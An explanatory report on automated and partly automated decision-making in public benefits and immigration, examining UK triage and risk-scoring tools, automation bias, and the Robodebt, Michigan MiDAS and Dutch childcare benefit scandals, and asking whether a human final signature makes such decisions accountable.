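# Automated decision-making in public benefits and immigration, and whether a human final decision makes it accountable

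## How software shapes a decision that an official signs

Governments use software at many stages of deciding who receives a benefit, a visa or asylum. Some systems carry out automated decision-making in the strict sense, meaning that software decides a person's case and either no human takes part or those who do cannot change the result. Many government systems are only partly automated, as Kazim and Tomlinson point out in *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* (2023). They select claims for staff to check, sort applications into queues, estimate the risk of fraud, summarize long files or recommend outcomes, and then an official signs the decision.

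Nobody has a complete list of these tools. The Public Law Project, a British legal charity, keeps a UK register that listed 55 tools in 2025, according to the Nuffield Foundation's *Public law litigation in the automated state*. In *When Is a Decision Automated?*, a study of migration and asylum, Palmiotto (2024) writes that the public mostly learns of a system after it has infringed someone's rights or a campaign group has uncovered it.

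Government departments tend to answer critics of such tools by saying that the software does not make the decision. When campaigners challenged a tool that sorted visa applications, the Home Office, the UK's immigration ministry, said it was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them". IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reports that the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs most UK benefits, has said staff will always take the decisions on claims that a model picks for review. Such statements can be true and still leave open whether anyone is answerable for the result, which depends on what the software did to the case before the official opened it and what the official could do about it.

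### From submission to appeal

A woman who has lost her job might claim a means-tested benefit, and a man might apply for a visa to visit his sister.

Software can act on the woman's claim before anyone reads it. A data-matching program compares her statements with other agencies' records, which may be wrong, and marks the discrepancies. *Social Protection Rights in the Age of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Frota, 2026) reports that Serbia's Social Card registry, launched in 2022, excluded an estimated 22,000 to 27,000 people, often because of outdated or misclassified data. The data included cars sold for scrap long before and a funeral donation listed as income. The system also left social workers less freedom to visit and check.

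Another program may show the official a risk score, a number or category that estimates how likely a case is to involve error, fraud or some other unwanted outcome. The DWP's Advances Model scores people who ask for an early payment of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. It was trained on past fraudulent claims and passes every request that scores above a threshold to staff, as Counsel's *Good decision making* explains. A flagged claim that is in order is a false positive. Even if the official clears it, the claimant may have to answer questions and wait for money she needs.

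The man's application goes through triage, which sorts cases into groups that are handled at different speeds, by different staff or with different levels of scrutiny. The Home Office's visa tool, in use from 2015 to 2020, put applicants into three risk levels, with nationality as one factor, and officers examined applicants at some levels more closely than at others. Other triage is mainly for managing workload. When EU citizens living in the UK had to apply to stay after Brexit, software sent the more complex cases to more senior staff. Palmiotto thinks "triage" is too mild a word for systems that mark people as suspects, and prefers "automated suspicion". In the Home Office's search for sham marriages, a high-risk rating could lead to interviews and house visits.

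Selection can also help people. A DWP model identifies child maintenance arrangements that are likely to break down, so caseworkers can step in early. The department estimates that this keeps an extra 715 cases a month out of arrears, according to a press release from the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog (*DWP is innovating to improve services for customers and value for taxpayers*).

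If the woman receives Universal Credit, she writes to her case manager through an online journal, where a model flags messages that may indicate a risk of harm. The official record, DWP's *Urgent Journal Messages*, notes that manual flagging used to take more than 24 hours, so the model does speed up the process. Case managers can add or remove a flag once they have reviewed the message, so an urgent message that the model misses has to wait until somebody reads it.

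At some point an official opens the man's file, which holds bank statements, an employer's letter and a travel history. A program can condense all this to a page. The Home Office intended a tool that summarises asylum cases to go live in January 2026, according to Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on AI tools in the asylum process* (2026). An official cannot weigh what a summary leaves out unless she goes back to the documents. One person interviewed for *Fault Lines* (2026), a study of AI in the UK public sector, described a social worker who used Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, to summarise an assessment and found that it "called out something completely different". She caught the mistake by reading, which used up some of the time the summary was meant to save.

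Software may also recommend an outcome. Avola, a program that applies benefit rules to a claimant's case, is listed in a public register as a decision support tool, which means software that sorts, scores, summarises or recommends while an official formally decides. The caseworker can override its recommendation. But a civil-society participant in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) noted that the register could not show the conditions caseworkers work under. They might be short of time, and might have to justify each override in a report that quality-assurance staff would check. The participant was raising a concern about how Avola is used, not reporting observed use. Still, caseworkers would probably override Avola less often if doing so required a report and agreeing took only a click.

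A program can also supply ready-made text for the refusal letter, such as a paragraph stating that the applicant has not shown he will leave at the end of his visit. That paragraph may be correct, but it would read the same if nobody had weighed the letter from his employer.

Both applicants may be able to challenge a refusal. Alshehri (2025), in *Challenges in Reviewing Automated Decision-Making in UK Administrative Justice*, lists internal review, appeal to a tribunal, complaint to an ombudsman and judicial review; the options available depend on the type of decision. Whoever hears the challenge starts from the file and the letter. Unless the department discloses the score or the queue, the applicant argues against the stated reasons without contesting the step that singled out the case.

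### Who decides, and on which cases

The Public Law Project's *Explaining algorithms and automation* (2019) separates full automation, such as a program that assesses and approves a visa application, from decision support, such as a risk score that a parole officer reads before assessing an offender. Benefits and visa offices also use software to select cases that an official then examines without seeing a score or advice, which fits neither category well. The official may judge each file independently, but she doesn't choose which files reach her. A department can also let software approve the easy applications and send the rest to staff. An official then signs every refusal, but the software has determined which applicants could be refused. Binns and Veale (2021), in *Is That Your Final Decision?*, argue that early automated steps can close off outcomes despite later human input, and that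 focusing on the final step distracts from the earlier ones.

Official usage blurs these differences. The New Zealand Law Commission, which began a review in 2026, defines automated decision-making as technology that assists decisions (*Law Commission to review automated decision-making by government*, 2026). Under the strict definition, most of the tools above would not count. A department's assurance that it does no automated decision-making is therefore hard to assess without knowing which definition it is using.

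"Human in the loop" means that a person must take part in a decision before it takes effect. The term doesn't distinguish an official who reviews the case carefully from one who only clicks. Frota observes that a caseworker may be in the loop without the authority, time, information or incentives to challenge a model. A decision is only nominally human if the person who signs it lacks the information, time or authority to reach a different result. European law tries to exclude such cases by requiring meaningful human involvement, which means that the person must really assess the case and be able to change the result.

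Even an official with time and authority may defer to the software. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Researchers first identified it in cockpit crews. Kazim and Tomlinson, following the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, distinguish errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the machine did not detect it. A caseworker makes an error of commission by stopping a payment because of a mistaken score, and an error of omission by accepting a forged bank statement because the file arrived in the low-risk queue. Experiments have given mixed results on how strongly officials show this bias.

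Accurate output can mislead too. Kazim and Tomlinson mention officials who use a recommendation made for one type of decision to make another. A hurried officer can treat a score meant only to choose files for checking as evidence against the applicant.

### Reasons, correction and consequences

A decision is accountable if someone must give reasons for it, someone can correct it, and someone bears the consequences if it was wrong. In practice, a decision signed by an official can meet some of these conditions without the others, even though the signature seems to secure all three.

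English law imposes no general duty on public bodies to give reasons, though a statute or the demands of fairness may create one. In his lecture *AI and Public Law*, UK Supreme Court justice Lord Sales (2025) recalls a ruling that a Home Secretary who set a prison tariff had to show "how his mind is working". Courts also distrust reasons that officials construct after a challenge. When an officer receives a file because of an unexplained score and signs standard text, the reasons she gives may have little to do with why the case went badly.

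A tribunal can reverse the woman's refusal without correcting the program. It may never learn why the program flagged her, and the program will treat the next claimant the same way. Appeals also don't help claimants who never bring them.

The claimant bears the consequences first, by going without money. Whether the caseworker, the department or the software supplier also bears any depends on rules that differ from place to place. In *Humans in the loop*, Wagner, Kuebler and Zalnieriute (2025) list liability among the questions that any such arrangement raises, along with the human's options, data and time. Under rules like those feared in Avola's case, the caseworker takes a personal risk only when she disagrees with the software.

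Courts review these decisions mainly through judicial review, which examines whether an official decision was lawful, fair and reasoned, without deciding the claim again. According to Sales, a decision can be challenged if the decision-maker followed an unfair procedure, exceeded their legal power, or chose something outside the range of reasonable responses. An applicant who wins usually gets a new decision, which may be another refusal.

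One of the oldest rules in this field is that an official with a legal discretion, or power to choose, may not hand it to someone else. Nor may she fetter it by following a policy so rigidly that she no longer considers the individual case. In *Lavender*, a 1970 case that Sales cites, the minister for housing refused permission to dig gravel because the minister of agriculture objected. The court set the refusal aside because the wrong minister had in effect made the decision. Automated advice raises the same difficulty when an official refuses an application because of a risk score.

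Officials may still take advice, so the dispute is about when advice becomes dictation. Sales suggests that using software could be lawful where the official can show that they exercised meaningful oversight, had the authority and competence to change the decision, and considered all the relevant data. Sales is a judge but gave this view in a lecture, so it is not binding. Kazim and Tomlinson noted in 2023 that courts had not yet applied these principles to automation bias. Judicial review also relies mostly on written evidence, and courts do not ordinarily order the disclosure of documents. Sales leaves open whether a claimant would have to prove that an entire system is flawed. Legal Futures' *Automated decision-making among new Law Commission projects* reports that the Law Commission, which proposes law reform for England and Wales, has taken up the subject because public law developed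 to hold human officials to account.

Sales gives triage as an example of a permissible aid. Software raises red flags, and a human examines the flagged cases in more detail. This seems right under the rule against surrendering discretion, but complying with that rule does not make the results fair.

### An invented example

In this invented example, a visa office receives 1,000 applications from group A and 1,000 from group B, and the two sets are equally sound. Software flags 40 per cent of group A and 10 per cent of group B. Officers examine flagged files in full and refuse 50 per cent of them. They look briefly at the rest and refuse 5 per cent.

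| Per 1,000 applications | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the software | 400 | 100 |
| Refusals among flagged files | 200 | 50 |
| Refusals among the rest | 30 | 45 |
| All refusals | 230 (23%) | 95 (9.5%) |

A person signed every refusal, and the officers treated both groups the same, refusing 50 per cent of flagged applicants and 5 per cent of unflagged ones. An audit of the officers alone would therefore clear them. The whole gap of 13.5 percentage points between the groups' refusal rates arose because one group was flagged more often.

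Automation bias could explain why officers refuse so many flagged files, but a difference in review time could produce the same pattern. Even officers who give the flag no weight in their decision will find more grounds for refusal in a flagged file if they spend an hour on it and five minutes on an unflagged one. Telling them to resist the software's advice would not remove that difference.

Unequal flagging occurs in real systems. An internal DWP analysis of a model that vets Universal Credit claims found statistically significant disparities related to age, disability, marital status and nationality, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. The invented case assumes that the groups' claims are equally sound, which disparities alone do not show. An officer with one file or an applicant with one refusal letter cannot see such disparities,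 because they appear only in figures for the whole process. An agency may have to consider such risks in an algorithmic impact assessment, a structured questionnaire in which it rates a system's risks and lists the safeguards.

Now suppose that one application in ten, in both groups, contains a forged document that only a full examination reveals, and that the flags are unrelated to forgery. Officers find 40 forgeries in group A and 10 in group B. They miss 60 in group A and 90 in group B because those files got only the brief look. The office's records now show four times as many forgeries in group A as in group B. If the department trains its next model on these records, the model may learn to rate group A as riskier.

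The officers cannot correct this from experience, because they never see the errors in files the software did not flag. In a benefits office, those errors may also harm the claimant, for example when a payment is too low. To find them, staff would have to fully examine a random sample of unflagged files. In the invented office, they would find forgeries in one in ten of the sampled files, the same rate as in the flagged files, which would show that the flags were no better than chance.

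## Australia and Michigan: debts and fraud findings issued without a human check

Australia and Michigan used automated systems to issue decisions, not just to sort claims for officials. Under the Australian scheme known as Robodebt, which ran from July 2015 to November 2019, the government told hundreds of thousands of people to repay part of their benefits, often because of a calculation that no official had checked. Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan used a computer system called MiDAS to accuse more than 40,000 people of unemployment fraud and penalise them with no human involvement. Both systems took over work that staff used to do and averaged people's earnings in a way that made honest reports look false.

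### How Robodebt turned an average into a debt

Australia's Social Security Act bases these benefits on what a person actually earned in each fortnight, so that people get help when they have little or no work. Employers may report only a single total for the financial year to the tax office, even for somebody who worked only part of it. A person with irregular work can therefore have accurate benefit and tax records that seem to contradict each other.

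The Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, had compared these records for years before Robodebt. A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, described the older practice in its 2023 report, and Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints its overview. Each year staff reviewed about 20,000 files that had large discrepancies and a strong likelihood of overpayment. A compliance officer read the file and asked the recipient whether there was a simple explanation. If that didn't settle the matter, the officer required the employer to supply detailed payment records, and the department could raise a debt only after that. Staff sometimes averaged a person's income, but only in limited circumstances and often after the recipient had agreed that the average matched their real earnings.

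Robodebt kept the comparison and dropped most of the investigation. The department told recipients to go online and explain the discrepancy. If they did not answer, could not explain it, or only confirmed the employer's figure, the system divided that figure evenly among the fortnights under review. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes a full year's figure being divided into 26 equal parts. Wherever a fortnight's share exceeded what the recipient could earn without losing benefit, the system recorded an overpayment. The department then demanded repayment, sometimes with a 10 per cent penalty. It deducted instalments from current benefits, used debt collectors against former recipients who did not respond, and could seize tax refunds.

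In an invented case, a warehouse worker earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights and then loses his job. For the other 13 fortnights of the year, he earns nothing and lawfully draws A$500 a fortnight in benefit. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200. His employer reports A$26,000 for the year, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight.

| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights out of work |
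|---|---|---|
| Real earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged earnings | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit paid | A$0 | A$500 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | Not claimed | A$100 |
| False overpayment | A$0 | A$400 |

Thirteen false overpayments of A$400 make a debt of A$5,200, or A$5,720 with the penalty, and he owes none of it. If his employer had entered the actual dates he worked, the same formula would have assigned A$2,000 to each fortnight he worked and nothing to the rest, producing no debt. The average also implies that he could have drawn A$100 of benefit in every fortnight he worked, A$1,300 in all, but a government looking for overpayments has no reason to offer him that.

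The fault affected ordinary cases as well as unusual ones. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, which summarises an expert report to the Royal Commission, points out that many people on benefits don't work standard full-time hours. Averaging worked particularly badly for students because the tax and academic years don't coincide.

### Who had to prove what

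Robodebt required recipients to prove that they had not been overpaid, for income going back as far as five years, whereas the department had previously gathered the evidence of an overpayment itself. The department had told people on its website to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had gone out of business or would not help, and some recipients did not want a former boss to learn that they had claimed benefits.

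Many people never looked for payslips. The department wrote to old addresses and to online accounts that former recipients no longer checked, and when people didn't reply, it averaged their income. In pilots in 2015, only about 40 per cent of recipients made contact, so the department could have expected most cases to end in a debt calculated by averaging. Staff who designed the letters deliberately left out the compliance division's telephone number to push people online. Those who logged in and confirmed a correct annual figure got no warning that the system would then average it. Felicity de Somerville, a Melbourne mother, had A$11,500 taken from her bank account without warning in 2017, according to Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026).

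The predicted savings depended on the staff time these choices saved. The plan covered 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, about fourteen times as many as staff would have reviewed in three years at the old rate. Officials expected it to save A$1.1 billion. The Royal Commission thought this estimate was mistaken because a discrepancy did not necessarily mean an overpayment, and compliance officers had probably already found most of the money when they reviewed the worst files.

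The scheme's first version suggests that an official at the end of the process would not have prevented the false debts. The Australian Public Service Commission's *Part A* lists that version as a "Manual Compliance Intervention program", and staff ran it by hand in 2015. When a recipient did not reply, they too based the debt on the employer's figure. An officer who followed that rule would have billed the warehouse worker for the same A$5,200. Under the older procedure, she would have asked his employer for payment records and seen that his wages stopped halfway through the year. That procedure protected people because staff had to look for evidence before raising a debt, and an official's approval of an averaged figure would not have given the same protection.

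### What officials and ministers knew

In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. Policy advice from the same department added that debts calculated this way might be wrong. In February 2015 ministers received a written briefing that the plan would need a change in the law. Scott Morrison, then minister for social services and later prime minister, signed the briefing on 20 February and agreed that officials should work on the necessary changes.

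By 3 March the warning had disappeared. The proposal drafted for Cabinet said that no legislation was necessary, did not mention averaging, and falsely claimed that the way of assessing income would stay the same. A Cabinet committee approved it on 25 March. The number of planned reviews was the same and the expected savings had barely changed, so the Royal Commission did not find it credible that anyone closely involved believed the plan was fundamentally different. It also observed that a law permitting the averaging would have had to change people's past entitlements, and that Parliament and the public would certainly have resisted such a law.

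The Royal Commission found that Morrison had "allowed cabinet to be misled". AAP's *Ministers taken to task for unlawful robodebt scheme* reports that he called its findings about him wrong and unsubstantiated. Alan Tudge, another minister, knew by January 2017 that the scheme was sending out inaccurate debt notices. He made improvements but would not reconsider its basic features. The commission thought the scheme would probably have ended if Christian Porter, a third minister, had promptly asked his department for legal advice in early 2017. Porter replied that he had acted in good faith on the advice he received.

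The commission found that Stuart Robert, a later minister, defended the accuracy of the debts with statistics he knew could not be right. Robert responded that he was the minister who had obtained the legal advice and closed the scheme. But The Canberra Times' *Prime Minister calls robodebt scheme a 'gross betrayal and a human tragedy'* reports that a former head of the department had testified that he at first dismissed her calls to end it.

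Outside bodies did not stop the scheme either. In April 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, concluded that it complied with the law. The Administrative Appeals Tribunal could review individual debts but was no real obstacle to the scheme as a whole. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the tribunal's successor publish first-instance decisions containing significant conclusions of law, and that the benefits agency bring important cases to senior officials' attention. These changes could let one person's successful appeal help others.

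### Refunds and settlements

The department stopped averaging incomes only after lawyers had tested whether the practice was legal. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior legal advisers, said that parts of the process did not comply with social security law. On 27 November the Federal Court made an order in *Amato v Commonwealth*, a case about one such debt. Carney (2026) explains in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the debt decisions were "irrational" in the legal sense because they were not supported by evidence that could prove a debt. The department had used an average instead of actual fortnightly income and made recipients disprove the result.

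According to an Ombudsman's report that Barnold Law (2021) reproduces, the government announced on 29 May 2020 that it would refund repayments on any debt based wholly or partly on averaging, and later reduced the outstanding debts to zero. In late 2020 it agreed to settle a class action, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth*, and the Federal Court approved the settlement in 2021. Morrison, by then prime minister, apologised in Parliament for the distress without admitting legal liability, according to TRT World's *Australia to probe scheme that ripped $1.2B from welfare recipients*.

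Carney, citing the Royal Commission, reports that 794,000 false debts were raised against 526,000 people and that the government had to repay or write off A$1.751 billion. InDaily's *Robodebt public servants face prosecution after royal commission report* (2023) says the government recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, so it appears to have cancelled more than half of the A$1.751 billion before collecting it.

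A second class action was settled in September 2025 for a further A$475 million in compensation, costing the government a total of A$548.5 million. Carney puts the affair's total cost at A$2.4 billion, slightly more than the two main sums combined, so he presumably counts other compensation as well. The budget package that contained Robodebt was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

### Individual responsibility

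The Royal Commission named six people in a sealed chapter and referred them to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, a federal body that investigates serious corruption. In June 2024 the anti-corruption commission declined to investigate. It said it was unlikely to find significant new evidence and could not impose a sanction or give victims a remedy, according to IDM's *Anti-Corruption Commission won’t pursue Robodebt referrals*. But it opened an investigation in April 2025 and published the results on 11 March 2026.

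The National Anti-Corruption Commission found serious corrupt conduct by two officials. It found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, intentionally misled Social Services officers while they were preparing the Cabinet proposal in 2015. Information Age's *Commission finds serious corrupt conduct in Robodebt rollout* reports that he knew of the 2014 advice. The commission also found that Serena Wilson of Social Services intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared Morrison and three officials of corrupt conduct.

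It did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors. A conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, while a corruption finding requires proof only on the balance of probabilities. Key statements from the investigation would also have been inadmissible in a criminal court. Both findings concern what the officials told other people in government, not who was responsible for the decision to use averaging, which had passed through two departments and a Cabinet committee.

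The two inquiries disagree about Morrison. The Royal Commission's sealed chapter said he "failed to meet his ministerial responsibility" to inform Cabinet properly and make sure the scheme was lawful, according to World Socialist Web Site (2026), a partisan outlet that quoted the chapter after its release. The anti-corruption commission considered the narrower question of whether he had acted corruptly, but it also rejected part of the criticism. SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt* reports that the commission did not accept that he should have realised the proposal was misleading, and attributed his failure to do so to shortcomings in the departments. Morrison (2026), in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, said the report cleared him of misleading Cabinet. The Royal Commission had also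 called for a legal framework for automated government decisions. In September 2026 an MP introduced a bill to create one, which was still before the House of Representatives when Tin Tức's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính* reported on it.

### MiDAS and the finding of fraud

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency made a similar arithmetical mistake, which led to the far more serious accusation of fraud. *Code and Consequences* (Gilman, 2026) reports that when the agency introduced its $47 million MiDAS system in 2013, it laid off a third of its staff, including nearly the whole fraud investigation unit. MiDAS spread a claimant's earnings in a quarter evenly over its weeks. Someone who earned $1,300 a week for six weeks and was then laid off for the remaining seven would have earned $7,800 that quarter, an average of $600 a week. For each week she truthfully reported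 no earnings, MiDAS would record $600.

Robodebt's average produced a debt, while MiDAS treated the discrepancy as possible fraud. It posted a questionnaire to the claimant's online account and gave her ten days to answer. If she missed the deadline or answered yes to one of the questions, MiDAS automatically determined that she had committed fraud. Fraud normally means making a false statement on purpose, but MiDAS did not consider whether a misstatement was intentional, negligent or accidental.

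Many people were unlikely to answer. MiDAS searched for discrepancies over the previous six years, and people who had stopped claiming benefits had no reason to open their accounts. Gilman, drawing on the federal appeals court's account in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, writes that the agency sent no email, letter or phone message asking them to look. The data were also poor because staff had not transferred the old system's records accurately and MiDAS did not take in some newer paper documents.

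After a fraud finding, the claimant's right to benefits ended at once. The agency demanded repayment of the benefits plus a 400 per cent penalty, so a disputed $1,000 could become a $5,000 debt before interest. Its letters gave no factual basis for the finding, and it often sent them to the wrong address or not at all. The claimant had thirty days to appeal, but most people learned of the finding after that deadline passed. The agency left more than 90 per cent of calls to its helpline unanswered.

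Michigan recovered the money by garnishing wages and seizing tax refunds. Within a year, its annual income from penalties rose from $3 million to $69 million. Some claimants lost their homes, and others struggled to find work because the fraud finding showed up in background checks. The number of bankruptcies is uncertain because Gilman gives it as more than a thousand in one place and over 11,000 in another.

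People who managed to appeal did reach a human. One administrative law judge wrote that the agency's evidence "would be laughable, were it not such a serious matter". The *Detroit Free Press* reported in 2017 that agency managers had complained about critical judges to a top official of the hearing system, who pressured the judges. By 2014 the agency had lost enough cases to know that something was wrong, but it kept issuing automated findings until 2015, when it faced federal pressure, a class action and intense press coverage.

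### How many findings were wrong

People usually cite MiDAS for an error rate of 93 per cent. That figure comes from a review of just over 22,000 fraud findings, about half of the automated total. Sources disagree about who carried out the review. Gilman describes a 2016 audit by the agency, while the appeals court in *Cahoo* attributed the review to the state's Auditor General. In both accounts, about 20,500 of the reviewed findings were wrong.

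The 93 per cent rate can't be applied to every finding without knowing how the reviewers chose their cases. Gilman cites a television report from August 2017 that the state reversed 44,000 fraud cases, or 70 per cent, which implies a total of around 63,000. If that total includes the first 22,000, somewhat under 60 per cent of the remaining findings were wrong, which is still a terrible record but clearly a lower rate.

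The state also reportedly found that about 44 per cent of fraud findings were wrong where staff had some involvement, but that figure and the number of cases behind it remain unconfirmed. Even if both this figure and the 93 per cent are right, they cannot establish that human involvement halved the error rate, because the agency did not randomly assign comparable cases to staff and software.

Suppose, for illustration, that 93 per cent of accusations were wrong when the claimant had not replied, and 44 per cent were wrong when an employer had sent in documents. If the computer decided every case of the first kind and staff approved every case of the second kind without reading it, the error rate would be 93 per cent for the computer and 44 per cent for staff, even though staff had corrected nothing. The comparison could also understate what staff contributed, if they received the hardest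 cases and the computer received the easiest. To measure the staff's contribution, the agency would have had to assign similar cases at random to staff or the computer and have independent reviewers judge both sets by the same standard.

The 44 per cent error rate would be alarming in any case. If the number of cases was large, it would mean that staff had taken some part in thousands of accusations and let them through even though nearly half were false. Staff may have lacked the time to check, or worked from the same faulty records as the software, but the error rate doesn't show which.

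### The Michigan lawsuits

In 2017 the Michigan legislature required humans to be involved in fraud determinations. The state refunded $20.8 million and dropped criminal charges against 186 people. The lawsuits, four of which Gilman traces, took much longer.

In *Zynda v. Arwood*, a federal case that ended in February 2017, Michigan agreed to stop making automated fraud findings and to have a human review each allegation. *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, a class action over the denial of a fair process, went to the Michigan Supreme Court and led to a $20 million settlement in 2024, nine years after the automated findings had stopped. Claimants brought *Saunders* in 2022 because the agency had made them repay before their appeals were over. The resulting $55 million settlement received preliminary approval in 2024 and was awaiting final approval in April 2025.

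The people and companies behind the system paid very little. Four claimants sued state officials and three private contractors in *Cahoo*. The federal appeals court dismissed the officials from the case in 2023, and two contractors settled in 2024 for $120,000 and $60,000. In newer litigation, claimants allege that the agency has broken the *Zynda* agreement and still improperly freezes benefits and seeks repayment.

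## The Netherlands: officials who reviewed childcare benefits without being told why

Unlike the people accused by MiDAS, Dutch parents who came under suspicion over childcare benefit had their files reviewed by an official. From April 2013 to November 2019, a risk model selected applications every month, and staff examined them before deciding what to pay. The tax authority still falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, and the repayments it demanded ruined many of them. The model, which accounts of the scandal often blame, was one cause among several. The largest repayments came from a legal rule that officials applied to any file they opened, however it had reached them.

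The state pays part of the childcare fees of parents who work or study, from 33.3 per cent for high earners to 96 per cent for the poorest, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). It pays in advance and settles the exact amount after the year ends, so a mistake in an application can leave parents with a debt. About 583,000 households were receiving the benefit at the time of a 2020 investigation by the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (*De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*). Toeslagen, the tax authority's benefits division, wanted to catch mistakes before it paid. It was also under political pressure over fraud, especially after a criminal group brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses, collected benefits in their names and sent them home with a little cash.

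### How the model ranked applications

Toeslagen staff built the model in 2013 for childcare and rent benefits. It was separate from SyRI, a Dutch system for linking welfare data that a court stopped in 2020. *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), a letter from the finance ministry to parliament, explains the method. Staff proposed indicators and supplied examples of applications that earlier manual reviews had found correct or incorrect. The model measured how well each indicator separated the two groups and weighted it accordingly. It also looked for thresholds, so if mistakes were more common among parents who lived over 10 kilometres from their childcare, for instance, a longer distance raised the score. Other values lowered it.

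The indicators for childcare included the type of care, the family's income, existing benefit debts, the number of children and whether the parent had a partner. A small parental contribution to the fees often counted heavily. *Indicatoren gebruikt bij het risicoclassificatiemodel voor kinderopvangtoeslag door de jaren heen*, an official list of the variables used from 2014 to 2019, also includes how often the applicant had moved and how many people were registered at the address.

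Another indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Staff included it because of the Bulgarian fraud and because, in their experience, applicants without Dutch nationality made more mistakes. A person with Dutch and Moroccan nationality counted as Dutch, while someone with only Swedish nationality did not. Being non-Dutch raised the score but could not produce a high one alone. The government later argued that a yes-or-no question about Dutch citizenship did not make nationality a risk factor. Amnesty International rightly rejected this argument, since the answer changed a person's score.

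The data protection authority objected that the model had no indicator for lawful residence, on which a foreigner's right to the benefit mainly depends. The model therefore treated all non-Dutch applicants as riskier, including those whose right to claim was beyond doubt. Toeslagen dropped the nationality indicator from the childcare model in October 2018 because it no longer helped to predict errors, not because it was discriminatory.

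Every month the model gave each pending application a score between 0 and 1. The average was 0.05, and more than 90 per cent of applications scored below 0.2. Most applications went through automatically, and those with the highest scores went to staff. Toeslagen gave the data protection authority two accounts of the cut-off. In one, staff received the applications with the 100 highest scores. In the other, they received in principle everything above 0.8, topped up with the next highest. The number of files sent to staff also depended on how many reviewers were free. Toeslagen later counted 26,054 childcare reviews between 2014 and 2019, which is about 370 a month.

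Staff regularly retrained the model on new examples, many of them files the model had selected. They added some randomly chosen applications, which should have reduced the risk of the model's earlier selections biasing its later ones. But reviewers' standards still determined which of the random applications counted as incorrect. If reviewers recorded an application as incorrect because a parent had not answered a letter, the model would learn to flag parents who don't answer letters.

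### What the official was told

The tax authority told the data protection authority in writing that the reviewer did not know why the system had selected a case. Amnesty International reached the same conclusion, but it relied on the data protection authority's investigation, so its finding is not independent confirmation. The finance ministry wrote in a letter that reviewers did not know the score either. Reviewers could see the application and the applicant's records, including nationality, which they needed to check lawful residence, but not whether nationality, income or distance had led the system to select the case.

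The model, which Amnesty International calls a black box, was opaque to reviewers and parents, but Toeslagen's own specialists could read the weight of each indicator on a scorecard. The data protection authority obtained eight of these scorecards, covering March 2016 to April 2019. Toeslagen could have told reviewers which indicators had raised a score, but they didn't know because of how the division organised the work.

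The reviewer had to check whether the application met the legal requirements. She could check records, telephone the parent, invite them to a service counter or ask for evidence in writing. New applicants waited for their first payment during the review, sometimes for several months. Amnesty International says that a family's benefit was suspended when it was selected for review, but the ministry says that existing recipients kept their old amount and waited only for an increase they had requested.

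*Data-analyse uitkomsten handmatige behandeling na selectie door het Risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, Toeslagen's own count, gives the results of the childcare reviews.

| Result of the review, 2014–2019 | Reviews | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit stopped | 10,181 | 39% |
| Benefit lowered | 6,155 | 24% |
| Benefit unchanged | 7,866 | 30% |
| Benefit raised | 1,813 | 7% |

Officials cut or stopped the benefit in 63 per cent of cases. This rate does not show that the model was accurate, because officials often acted after receiving no reply. They wrote for evidence in 18,306 of the reviews and received none in 7,946 of those. The ministry has acknowledged that staff wrongly corrected benefits when parents sent no documents, or when Toeslagen failed to properly record the documents parents had sent.

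*Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), another study by the agency, examined a sample of 600 childcare files that the model had selected. It found that 221 parents had sent no reply or an incomplete one, and that Toeslagen had reminded only 71 of them. The study counted a missing reminder against the agency because staff then moved straight to lowering or stopping the benefit. Robodebt also treated a failure to reply as grounds for a finding, but used a formula to do so rather than a person, as Toeslagen did.

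The median result across all childcare reviews was a cut of €1,526, but 4,742 of the 16,336 cuts were more than €10,000, and the largest was €75,224. Parents formally objected after only about 6 per cent of reviews.

### Why small errors led to large debts

Toeslagen read the law as making the benefit all or nothing. A family could lose everything it had received if a signature was missing from the childcare contract, or if the parent paid their own share late or not in full. Suppose a childcare place costs €12,000 a year and a poor family is entitled to 96 per cent of that, or €11,520. The parent should pay the remaining €480 but pays only €400. If the state reduced the benefit in proportion to the fees actually paid, €11,920, it would reclaim about €77. Under the strict reading, it reclaimed the full €11,520. A rich family that made the same mistake would owe about €4,000, because it had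 received less.

When staff had labelled a parent a fraudster, and the parent owed more than €3,000 or had received more than €10,000 in a year, Toeslagen also added a finding of deliberate intent or gross negligence without checking for either. The parent then lost the right to repay in instalments. Toeslagen used the €3,000 threshold to speed up decisions on thousands of requests for payment plans. It made these findings without a risk score and with little human judgement. Of the 20,022 people whom the model selected over childcare benefit, 2,023 received such a finding at some point after their review.

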